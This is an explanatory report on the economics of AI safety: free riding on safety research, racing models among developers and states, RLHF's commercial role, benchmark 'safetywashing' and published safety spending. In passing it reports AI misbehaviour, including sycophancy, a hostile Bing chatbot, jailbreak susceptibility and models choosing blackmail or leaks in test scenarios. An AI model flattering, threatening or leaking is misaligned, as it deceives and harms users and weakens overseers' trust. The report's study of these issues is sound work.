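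A developer may also take too much risk because it underestimates the danger. It would make this mistake even if it had to pay for all the harm, so charging it more would not help much. Better evidence would help more, and other developers could use it too.

Some founders care about strangers and may spend more on safety than profit alone would justify. Anthropic's founders will keep a special class of shares that lets them largely run the company, according to thezvi, so they could in principle accept lower profits. But thezvi thinks Anthropic's S-1 plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and reads it as ruling out slowing down unless the rest of the industry does too.

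## Free riding and racing among developers

The single developer in the first worked example captured a tenth of the benefit of its safety research and spent $9 million, although $99 million would have been best for society. Five such developers will also spend $9 million in total, not $9 million each, if they can all use one another's results and the benefit depends only on their total spending.

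Let *X* be the five developers' total spending in millions of dollars. The benefit to society is again 100·ln(1+*X*), and each developer captures a tenth of it no matter who paid. The next dollar is therefore worth 10/(1+*X*) dollars to each developer, which falls to one dollar when the total reaches $9 million. A developer adds $2 million if its rivals already spend $7 million, and nothing if they spend $9 million. If the five acted as one company, they would count the half of the benefit that they capture together, so the next dollar would be worth 50/(1+*X*) dollars to them and they would stop at $49 million.

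| $ million | Choosing separately | Acting jointly | Social optimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total spending | 9 | 49 | 99 |
| Total benefit minus spending | 221.3 | 342.2 | 361.5 |
| Each developer's gain, if they split the bill equally | 21.2 | 29.3 | 26.3 |

Joint action would recover $121 million of the $140 million that society loses when developers choose separately. The developers would gain too, and even the social optimum would leave each of them better off than choosing separately. But each would gain more if the others paid and it did not. If four developers pay $9.8 million each, the fifth gains $29.3 million by paying its share and $36.9 million by paying nothing.

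A generous developer may add little to total safety research. If one spends $7 million, the others cut their combined spending to $2 million, and the total stays at $9 million. The total rises only if the generous developer spends more than $9 million by itself. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) predicts that developers will free ride in this way on training data that makes AI systems safer. It adds that developers who spend longer collecting such data may become less competitive, depending on how much customers care about safety.

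### The sum, the best effort and the weakest effort

Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) contrasted the usual sum with the best-shot and weakest-link cases described earlier. The table applies all three to the five developers, replacing *X* with the largest single budget for best effort and the smallest for weakest effort.

| $ million | Sum | Best effort | Weakest effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
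| Choosing separately | 9 in all | 9 by one developer, nothing by the rest | Up to 9 each, 45 in all |
| Acting jointly | 49 in all | 49 by one developer | 9 each, 45 in all |
| Social optimum | 99 in all | 99 by one developer | 19 each, 95 in all |

When only the best effort counts, any budget smaller than the largest adds nothing, so one developer pays for research and the other four do none. Those four gain $23 million each, while the one that pays gains $14 million, so each developer would rather wait for another to start.

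When only the weakest effort counts, a developer that cuts its spending also reduces its own protection, so it has no reason to free ride. The developers can reach $9 million each without any agreement. They would also choose that amount jointly, because raising the lowest budget by a dollar takes five dollars in total. The remaining gap, between $9 million and $19 million, comes entirely from benefits to outsiders. But no developer gains by spending more than its lowest-spending rival, so they could also get stuck at any lower level, including zero. Barbieri and Malueg studied this case in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, assuming that each participant knows only its own costs. They found that several outcomes were possible and that even the best was inefficient.

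Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory by having people contribute one after another. As predicted, free riding was least common when the outcome depended on the weakest effort and most common when it depended on the best. Companies may behave differently, but this ranking follows from the incentives.

Inventing an alignment method is close to the best-effort case, while using it is close to the weakest-effort case if one unguarded model is enough to cause a disaster. Either can also depend more on everyone's combined effort, because researchers build on one another's partial results and each developer's accidents may be a separate danger.

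So free riding should be worst for inventing a method and mildest for using it, provided every developer has enough to gain. But if one of the five captures 2% of the benefit instead of 10%, it stops spending at $1 million, and the others have no reason to spend more than that. Raising everyone's spending to $9 million would leave that developer $4.8 million worse off and each of the others $8.1 million better off. The four could cover its loss and still gain about $28 million between them, but they would have to agree on who pays.

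### When safety costs a developer its lead

In these examples, a developer that pays for safety loses only money. If the work also takes time, it may lose its lead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) later restated. In the model, each competitor has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. Choosing more safety slows the competitor down.

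Suppose two developers are racing, and each one's speed equals its capability minus its safety level. The leader is 0.3 ahead in capability, both know this, and both consider losing as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose full safety, the follower could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7, and would do so. To be secure, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.3, where the follower could win only by cutting its own to zero. The chance of disaster is then 70%. If losing were worth half as much as winning, the leader could stay secure with a safety level of 0.6.

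Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described a race between AI companies as a collective action problem. If every company cuts its safety work, they all end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before, but with more dangerous products. Drug companies also race to market, but regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the harm from unsafe products than AI companies do. Askell and colleagues thought cooperation was more likely where companies trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating, lose little if others cheat, gain little by cheating, and would all suffer if everyone cheated. They also conceded that being first may not be worth much, since a latecomer can use the leader's research for free. That would weaken the race but might make the free riding worse.

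### How much faster developers go when they race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three developers, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing to devote to capability research throughout that period. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys what all three stand to gain. If no catastrophe occurs, one developer wins a commercial prize, and finishing the race earlier improves a developer's chance of winning it. A developer one year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time.

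Slowing development gives safety research more time to make later models safer, but it also means people live with dangerous systems for longer. In Gan's main scenario, the extra safety knowledge matters more than the longer exposure. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, neither racing developers nor a common rule would slow development.

A developer that delays by a month gets its payoff later, which costs it 0.25% of the value. It also loses some of its chance at the prize, which costs another 2.5%. And it counts only its own third of what a catastrophe would destroy, so the delay must remove three times as much danger before it is worthwhile:

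racing developer's threshold = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month

threshold under a common rule = *r* = 0.25% a month

Here *N* is the number of developers and *r* is the monthly loss from waiting. κ measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. Danger is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period, and each threshold is the smallest cut in danger that makes another month of delay worthwhile. Under a common rule, all three developers wait together and one of them still wins the prize, so the only loss to weigh is the 0.25% from waiting.

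| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each developer counts all the danger its research adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months follows from the paper's formula for arrival dates.)

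A common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing only the reward for arriving first cuts it by 63 points, or 91% of that reduction. But if developers first start counting all the danger they add, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the reward then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The share depends on the order because the reward and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. A developer that ignores two thirds of the damage will take the same risk for a third of the reward. Averaged over both orders, removing the reward accounts for 65% of the reduction.

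Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The contest's share of the racing was then 69% in the first order and 20% in the second, an average of 44%. At this lower level of danger, the harm that developers ignore explains slightly more of the racing than the prize does.

These results describe a scenario, and the figures of 18 months and 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing on capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The contest must be very strong if developers race even though they know they face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

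Real developers may hurry because they think the danger is low. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, developers in the model would spend more than half their computing on capability research even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5–10%, though the estimate for a full-speed race should probably be higher than for AI in general. The model therefore can't show that competition makes real developers hurry.

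The 69-month figure applies only if developers can wait as long as they like. A rule that allowed at most 12 months of delay would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47%. The common rule also maximizes only the developers' own gains. Like the $49 million in the earlier example, those gains leave out losses to strangers, which would justify more caution, and customers' gains from better AI, which might justify less.

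One developer acting alone achieves much less than the rule does. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction from a common rule. Spending more on safety also works less well than one might hope. When all three developers must spend 25% of their computing on safety, they raise capability research to 75%, taking the extra from customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. (The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 leaves speed to each company, so in this model it doesn't slow the race.)

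### What if developers published everything?

Gan finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace, even without a limit on speed, if each published all its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve a developer's chance of winning the prize. Each developer's research would also speed up its rivals' progress, a benefit the developer has no reason to consider. In the model, this benefit exactly offsets the danger to rivals, which the developer also ignores.

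Spillovers normally lead to too little research, but in Gan's model the developers start with too much. The two effects cancel exactly only because Gan assumes that contributing research has no drawback apart from its effect on the shared frontier. If developers could earn money by using the same computing power to serve customers, each would have some reason to leave the research to the others, and they might go even slower than the common rule requires.

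Real releases fall short of this ideal, as Gan points out, because they come late, leave out private research, and reach foreign rivals. DeepMind, for example, reportedly delays some papers by six months. If that produced a six-month head start, its odds against a rival in the model would rise by a factor of about 1.6. Private research restores the reason to hurry, and the model doesn't include foreign rivals. It also treats catastrophe as a loss of control by the developers, so it leaves out criminals who might use published findings. The result is a reason to re-examine how secrecy affects speed, but it doesn't show that developers should publish everything.

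### When danger slows the race by itself

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about what developers might do voluntarily. Their model has two firms, which can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and there is danger only while the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of it. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does:

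profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety. If full speed is 1 and safety advances at speed *g*, the outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous it is to race:

| Danger of racing | What can last |
| --- | --- |
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| λ between the two limits | Racing or keeping pace with safety |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Keeping pace, but not a race in which both always go at full speed |

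The lower limit is the extra profit growth when both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety. If the danger is smaller than that, they prefer to race. The upper limit is what a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the danger is greater than that, the leader will slow down for a while even without cooperation.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. A danger of 0.9 falls between them, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one such example, a leader facing a rival that always races would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it races, although both firms would prefer to keep pace together. If safety advanced at nine tenths of full speed, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same danger would be enough to stop both firms from racing forever.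 But even when danger is high, a leader whose AI is far ahead of safety may keep racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

The models give different results partly because they address different questions. Gan assumes that developers race and works out how strong the contest must be, while Fudenberg and Koh work out whether firms would race at all. The models also differ in who creates the danger. In Gan's model, each of the three developers adds to the danger, so one that slows down removes only part of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the leading system, so the leader can reduce it alone until its rival catches up.

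In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also respond to each other, while Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole period. A firm may keep pace with safety because it expects its rival to start racing if it cheats. This works only if the rival can see the cheating in time. If firms can hide new models until they deploy them, a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before anyone reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can therefore cooperate only if the delay in detecting cheating is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could help by revealing progress sooner.

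Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had found the opposite, that competitors take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. In their model, competitors choose only once, so they can use this information to decide how much safety to sacrifice but not to punish cheating. Real developers can respond to each other's choices, so the later result is more relevant to them, as long as a developer that is overtaken still has time to catch up.

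*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Its players decide when to deploy a dangerous system, and all of them suffer if it causes a catastrophe. Because everyone faces the same loss, it cancels out when a player compares deploying now with letting a rival go first, so a worse catastrophe does not slow the race. Whether greater danger restrains a developer therefore depends on whether its delay makes a catastrophe less likely or merely lets someone else cause it.

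### More competitors

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of disaster. Above a certain number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI would, on average, leave them worse off.

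A firm can have good reason to join such a race if it can't escape the consequences by staying out. Take a firm that would lose $200 billion in a disaster, and assume that whoever wins has a 50% chance of causing one. Staying out means an expected loss of $100 billion. By joining, the firm gets a one in five chance of winning a prize that is worth $150 billion if all goes well, which reduces its expected loss to $85 billion. Yet winning is worth −$25 billion on average, since the firm is as likely to lose $200 billion as to gain $150 billion. (The example assumes that joining doesn't make a disaster more likely.)

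This may explain why some company leaders both warn about AI and race to build it. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, adds that firms may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure on all of them. Firms could have this motive even if they weren't especially concerned about the public.

Gan also finds that danger increases with the number of competitors. Developers spend 11% of their computing on capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and the maximum of 95% when there are four or five. This calculation assumes that, for a given share spent on capability research, the industry's total danger is the same however many developers there are. If each new developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, developers may spend less on capability research as their number grows, although the total risk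 still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and makes it safer if there are few firms but more dangerous if there are many. A firm that can make a believable promise to slow down may persuade its rivals to do the same. This is more hopeful than the spending example, in which rivals responded to one developer's extra spending by cutting their own safety work. But in Gan's model, rivals may respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize is small compared with what every surviving developer gets.

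| | What a developer chooses | When it chooses | What can slow the race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gan | Computing for capability research | Once | A common rule, or immediate publication of every finding |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Its speed | At any time | Enough danger, especially if rivals can see each other's progress |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | Once | Fewer firms, or a believable promise to slow down |

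The first two models are of little use for studying free riding on safety research, because in one, developers can't choose how much to spend on it, and in the other, safety advances without anyone paying. Having fewer competitors might reduce both racing and free riding, but it would also weaken the competition that lowers prices.

### Free riding between states

Governments that pay for safety research are in much the same position as the five developers. Published results also protect people in other countries, so each government can wait for another to do the work. Limits on dangerous AI create a similar problem, and each government also fears falling behind the others if it adopts them.

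In a simple example, limiting AI development costs a country $40 billion in lost growth and reduces expected losses from disasters by $30 billion at home and another $30 billion in one other country.

| Net gain, $ billion | Country B sets limits | Country B doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Country A sets limits** | A: +20, B: +20 | A: −10, B: +30 |
| **Country A doesn't** | A: +30, B: −10 | A: 0, B: 0 |

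Each country does better without limits whatever the other does, so neither sets them, and both miss out on a gain of $20 billion. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes the same temptation in a race between two states. Each may rush a risky technology into use because its rival could otherwise benefit from being first.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this picture. It argues that racing increases the risks, that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race. The first point could change the example's conclusion. If limits reduced expected losses by $50 billion in each country, each would gain $10 billion by setting them alone. The third matters because, in the table, the other country's choice is fixed. The disagreement is largely about how much danger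 a country creates for itself by racing, which nobody has measured well.

Biological weapons offer a rough precedent for restraint. According to one argument in *Information Hazards in AI Races*, countries have rarely used them, even though the treaty against them is weak, because they are quite likely to infect the side that uses them. Governments might show similar restraint with AI if they came to believe that their own systems endangered them, but a slow-moving or uncertain danger is easier to ignore than an infection.

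Large countries also have more reason to act than small ones. A country with 1% of the world's wealth might bear about 1% of the economic damage from a global disaster, yet it could gain a lot by attracting a developer that wants looser rules. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so national rules may lead countries to compete for them without making development safer. If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, a single permissive country could undo much of what the others achieve.

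## Safety research that also makes AI more capable

Some safety work can help a developer compete. A method that makes a model follow its operator's intentions more closely can also make it more useful, and customers pay for usefulness. Developers then have a reason to do the work even if they care little about the benefit to the rest of society. But higher revenue can fund more capability research and attract new competitors, so the same method may lead to dangerous systems sooner.

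### How learning from human feedback became a product

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model starts by learning to predict text, which doesn't by itself make it helpful. Given a question, it may continue with five more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers usually begin by training it on good answers that people have written. For RLHF, the model then writes several answers to the same request, and people pick the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices:

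chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. Finally, the developer trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far:

training target = score − β × distance from the starting model

A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

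In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017. He wanted a basic solution to alignment that researchers could build and then improve. He expected problems where people can't judge the consequences of an answer. He hoped to move on to techniques in which AI systems help people judge. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, later that year.

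People disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano thought that imitating good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that the public was mostly reacting to a convenient chat window and to AI progress it had not noticed before. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic replied that RLHF had fixed the biggest problem with earlier chatbots by giving developers finer control, including over controversial remarks. The critic's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was hostile to some users in early 2023. Commenters believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but they were guessing, and Bing's ability to search the web gave users another way to provoke it.

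The critic estimated that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano thought $10 billion was unreasonable until the critic explained that total investment was $200–500 billion, which made the increase 2–5%. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, reasoning that the money went to companies aiming directly at AGI and started a race between Microsoft and Google. These are informal guesses by two people who had thought about the question a lot, and there seem to be no better estimates.

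### Do safety scores just track capability?

Developers often demonstrate safety with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether better scores reflect safety research or merely more capable models. They use the title word to mean presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and combined the results into one number:

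capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Each *z* is a model's result on one test, in standard deviations from the average. The weights *w* come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of tests that spreads the models out most. The resulting score captured 71% of the variation across the tests. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and correlated the two rankings. The correlation can range from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones. They treated correlations below 40% as low; the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average.

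| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
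| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have shared | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues studied safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher means safer, and found that about half were closely tied to capability. Developers can raise those scores simply by training a bigger model, so the study argues that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow. Sycophancy is one such problem, since more capable models tended to score worse on it. The correlation was almost the same in models without chat training (−65.6%), which suggests that RLHF is not the main cause, even though people may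 reward flattery.

Two ways of scoring the same property can give different results. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. One common measure of this, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a direct measure of calibration error correlated at only 20.1%. For a model that is equally confident in all its answers, the reason is easy to see:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

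A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0.24, while one that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time has a better score of 0.09. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but a developer could advertise the better score as a safety improvement.

The correlations are across finished models from many developers, so they don't show that any particular safety method made a model more capable. The companies with the strongest models might also do the most safety training. Whether Chatbot Arena is a safety benchmark is debatable, and choosing different benchmarks would change the "about half" figure. Ren and colleagues' claim that alignment theory is counterproductive has the least support in their data. They left out areas without established benchmarks, such as transparency and hidden backdoors, where theory may be more useful.

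### What later studies found

Later work mostly supports the finding that the answer depends on the benchmark. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a rank correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. With the first nine models, the second figure had been 0.85. That is a good reason to be careful with correlations from a couple of dozen models, including those in "Safetywashing". (R-Judge's headline score has a more basic flaw, because calling every record unsafe would beat five of the 21 models with valid results.)

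*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had counted as a test of alignment. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Both results fit Ren and colleagues' tentative distinction between models' knowledge about safety, which rises with capability, and their behavior, which often doesn't improve.

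*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found that, across ten models and ten languages, better general knowledge went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers removed each model's and each language's average. Language ability therefore doesn't explain why a model is safer in one language than in another. This result doesn't quite rebut Ren and colleagues, because they measured differences between models, and removing each model's average removes those differences.

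*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models consistently. Benchmarks labelled as tests of refusal or bias often disagreed, and sometimes ranked models in opposite orders. This makes it harder to generalize about "safety benchmarks", because findings from three bias benchmarks may not apply to a fourth. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) similarly found, for small language models, that how much safety scores reflected capability depended heavily on the design of each set of tests.

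Developers can make AI safer without waiting for it to become more capable. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, safety training reduced the agents' vulnerability by much more than would be expected from general improvement alone.

### Which projects a profit-seeking developer would choose

Three hypothetical projects each cost $20 million, prevent $100 million of harm to third parties, and save the developer $5 million in lawsuits. They differ only in how they affect the product.

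| $ million | Effect on product profits | Developer's total gain | Gain minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training that makes answers more accurate as well as less harmful | +40 | 45 | +25 |
| Removing weapons knowledge that customers never use | 0 | 5 | −15 |
| Making an AI agent wait for human approval | −10 | −5 | −25 |

All three are worth doing for society if the first doesn't speed up anything dangerous, but the developer would do only the first. Public funding for it would probably achieve nothing, because the developer would do it anyway. The shortage of safety work should be worst for safeguards that make the product slower or less capable. Researchers call this loss of performance a safety tax. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) shows that because of this tax, cheaper computing can reduce safety if making a system safe takes much more effort as its performance rises.

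There are no good figures on what developers spend on each kind of safety work. Delaney and colleagues' survey found the most papers on human feedback and none on controlling misaligned models, as one would expect if profit guided the choice. Interpretability came second, which is harder to explain this way because customers rarely pay for it. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research*, saw more work at the company on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons, than on power-seeking AI. Several of these practical risks could cause a scandal, which suggests that developers want to avoid bad publicity as well as improve their products. But this is one person's impression, and bioweapons work mainly protects people who aren't customers.

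Developers may gain more from some neglected safety work as AI improves. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that a developer can't make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research. OpenAI delayed training runs after the Hugging Face break-in, an example of how expensive poor control can become. A developer that relies on thousands of agents would have its own reasons to pay for research on controlling them.

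Funders could try to use the correlations to find neglected work. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that pays only for projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a threshold. But the method in "Safetywashing" measures a benchmark's correlation with capability across many models, while a grant funds a single project. Applicants could also choose a benchmark that makes their work look unrelated to capability, and a low correlation doesn't show that the work is good.

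### Does the capability gain do more harm than good?

The main argument against safety methods that also make AI more useful is that they may leave less time to prepare for more dangerous models. If RLHF made chatbots profitable sooner, for example, it also brought forward the investment and competition that followed. Developers may also offset a safety improvement by taking more risks. If a method halves the danger of each release but the developer releases three times as often, the total danger rises by half. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses a model of this trade-off to warn that technical safety research alone may not be enough.

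Defenders reply that researchers need capable models to study the failures that matter. For example, a model too weak to deceive anyone is a poor test of a defence against deception. Christiano expects most effective safety work to come when systems are close to being dangerous. He also thinks that holding back useful methods only postpones progress, which would then come faster and more abruptly. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* adds that capability research can increase how much a reasonable developer will give up for safety, because a developer whose model is already useful gains less from improving it further. This argument is weaker if rivals improve just as fast, because the developer then can't give up much without falling behind.

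*Against racing to AGI* has a good answer to the claim that safety research needs frontier models. Racing shortens the time researchers have at every level of capability. If they need a year to learn how to control one generation of models, getting that generation sooner doesn't help when the next one arrives six months later. AI systems could speed up safety research, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety may benefit less than capability because safety is harder to measure.

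The strongest argument for safety methods that also make AI more useful is that developers adopt them. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a forum post, argues that cautious developers will accept new safeguards, slow down, and lose the lead to reckless competitors. The post concedes that its weakest premise may be that safety slows developers down. That premise was false for RLHF, which even developers with no interest in alignment had a commercial reason to use. When protection depends on the least careful developer, a mediocre safeguard that every developer wants may do more good than an excellent one that only careful developers will adopt.

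### Which findings to publish

People who favour selective publication worry most about findings that reveal how models work. Anthropic's interpretability researchers described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that spot a repeated pattern and continue it, and these helped inspire a new model design called H3. Commenters on *Interpretability externalities case study* doubted that H3 was strong evidence for this worry, since designs with extra built-in structure usually lose to simpler ones trained with more computing power. But attention was an exception, and *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits close study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. A small number of findings may cause most of the harm, and nobody can retract them once they are public.

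Alignment methods can also be dangerous without improving capability. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling a model's behaviour in detail may help people misuse it, and that alignment papers should include a short assessment of this risk.

Supporters of open publication argue that there are too few safety researchers for their work to speed up capability research much. If ten people work on capability for each one working on safety, moving every safety researcher to capability would increase the capability effort by only about a tenth. They add that secrecy could slow safety research by much more than that, because others couldn't check or extend the results. The argument is good for ordinary papers but weaker for a rare breakthrough, whose effect doesn't depend on how many people were looking for it.

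Some researchers therefore suggest showing risky findings to a few trusted colleagues first and publishing the rest widely. A developer is badly placed to make that judgement alone. *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that withholding a finding can be right when it would help others build more capable models, but notes that the developer may then keep the advantage for itself. From outside, caution and ordinary commercial secrecy look the same. (The post suspects that lack of time explains most unpublished safety work.)

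### What would settle the dispute

For a method that everyone would adopt, the two sides could agree on a simple comparison:

net reduction in risk = risk the method removes − (weeks of preparation lost × risk that one more week would remove)

Suppose another week of preparation would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. If ChatGPT's release took away one to four weeks of preparation, as Christiano estimates, it raised that chance by 0.05 to 0.2 points. If it took away 8 to 16 weeks, as the critic estimates, it raised the chance by 0.4 to 0.8 points. RLHF was worth it if it has removed more risk than its share of that increase.

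The first term is the easiest to study. A developer could train the same model with and without a method and test both versions for dangerous behaviour and for capability, which avoids comparing models that differ in many other ways. The number of weeks lost depends on how soon someone else would have found the method, and the history of independent discoveries in AI could give a rough estimate. The value of a week is the hardest to estimate. Extra time before dangerous systems arrive is valuable if safety findings from older models still apply to newer ones, and in that case the critics of RLHF have a stronger argument. Extra time with today's models is worth much less if researchers have to start again with each generation.

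## How much is spent on AI safety and how much would be justified

Nobody publishes a total for spending on AI safety. The best figures come from separate organizations and count different things.

| Who pays | Figure | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development went to safety | One week in July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | 373 full-time safety staff, out of more than 11,000 employees | March 2026 |
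| British government | About £66 million for the AI Security Institute | Each year |
| American government | $10 million for its AI testing centre | Fiscal 2026 |
| Western philanthropists | $250–600 million | Each year, as estimated in 2026 |

### What developers disclose

The 6% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that safety's share was 12% in research that AI systems carried out themselves. Anthropic considers both figures conservative because it counted computing that served safety and capabilities equally as capability work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic also accepts that computing is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people. The figures also cover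 only one week in July, which may not have been typical.

Anthropic has not given the figure in dollars. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the company's draft prospectus left out spending on safety research and called the returns on it unclear. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Six percent of that is about $540 million, which is probably much too high an estimate for computing used for safety research, because the bill includes serving customers. It also leaves out salaries.

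A columnist asked the four companies how many people they had working on safety, and they declined to say. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, then estimated the staff count by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports the result as a little over 3% of staff. The search was generous in some ways, since it included fellows on temporary contracts, but it could easily have missed people whose profiles give little detail. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low but still gave no figures of their own. Anthropic objected that safety work is spread across its teams and that the estimate of 119 for its own staff was far too small.

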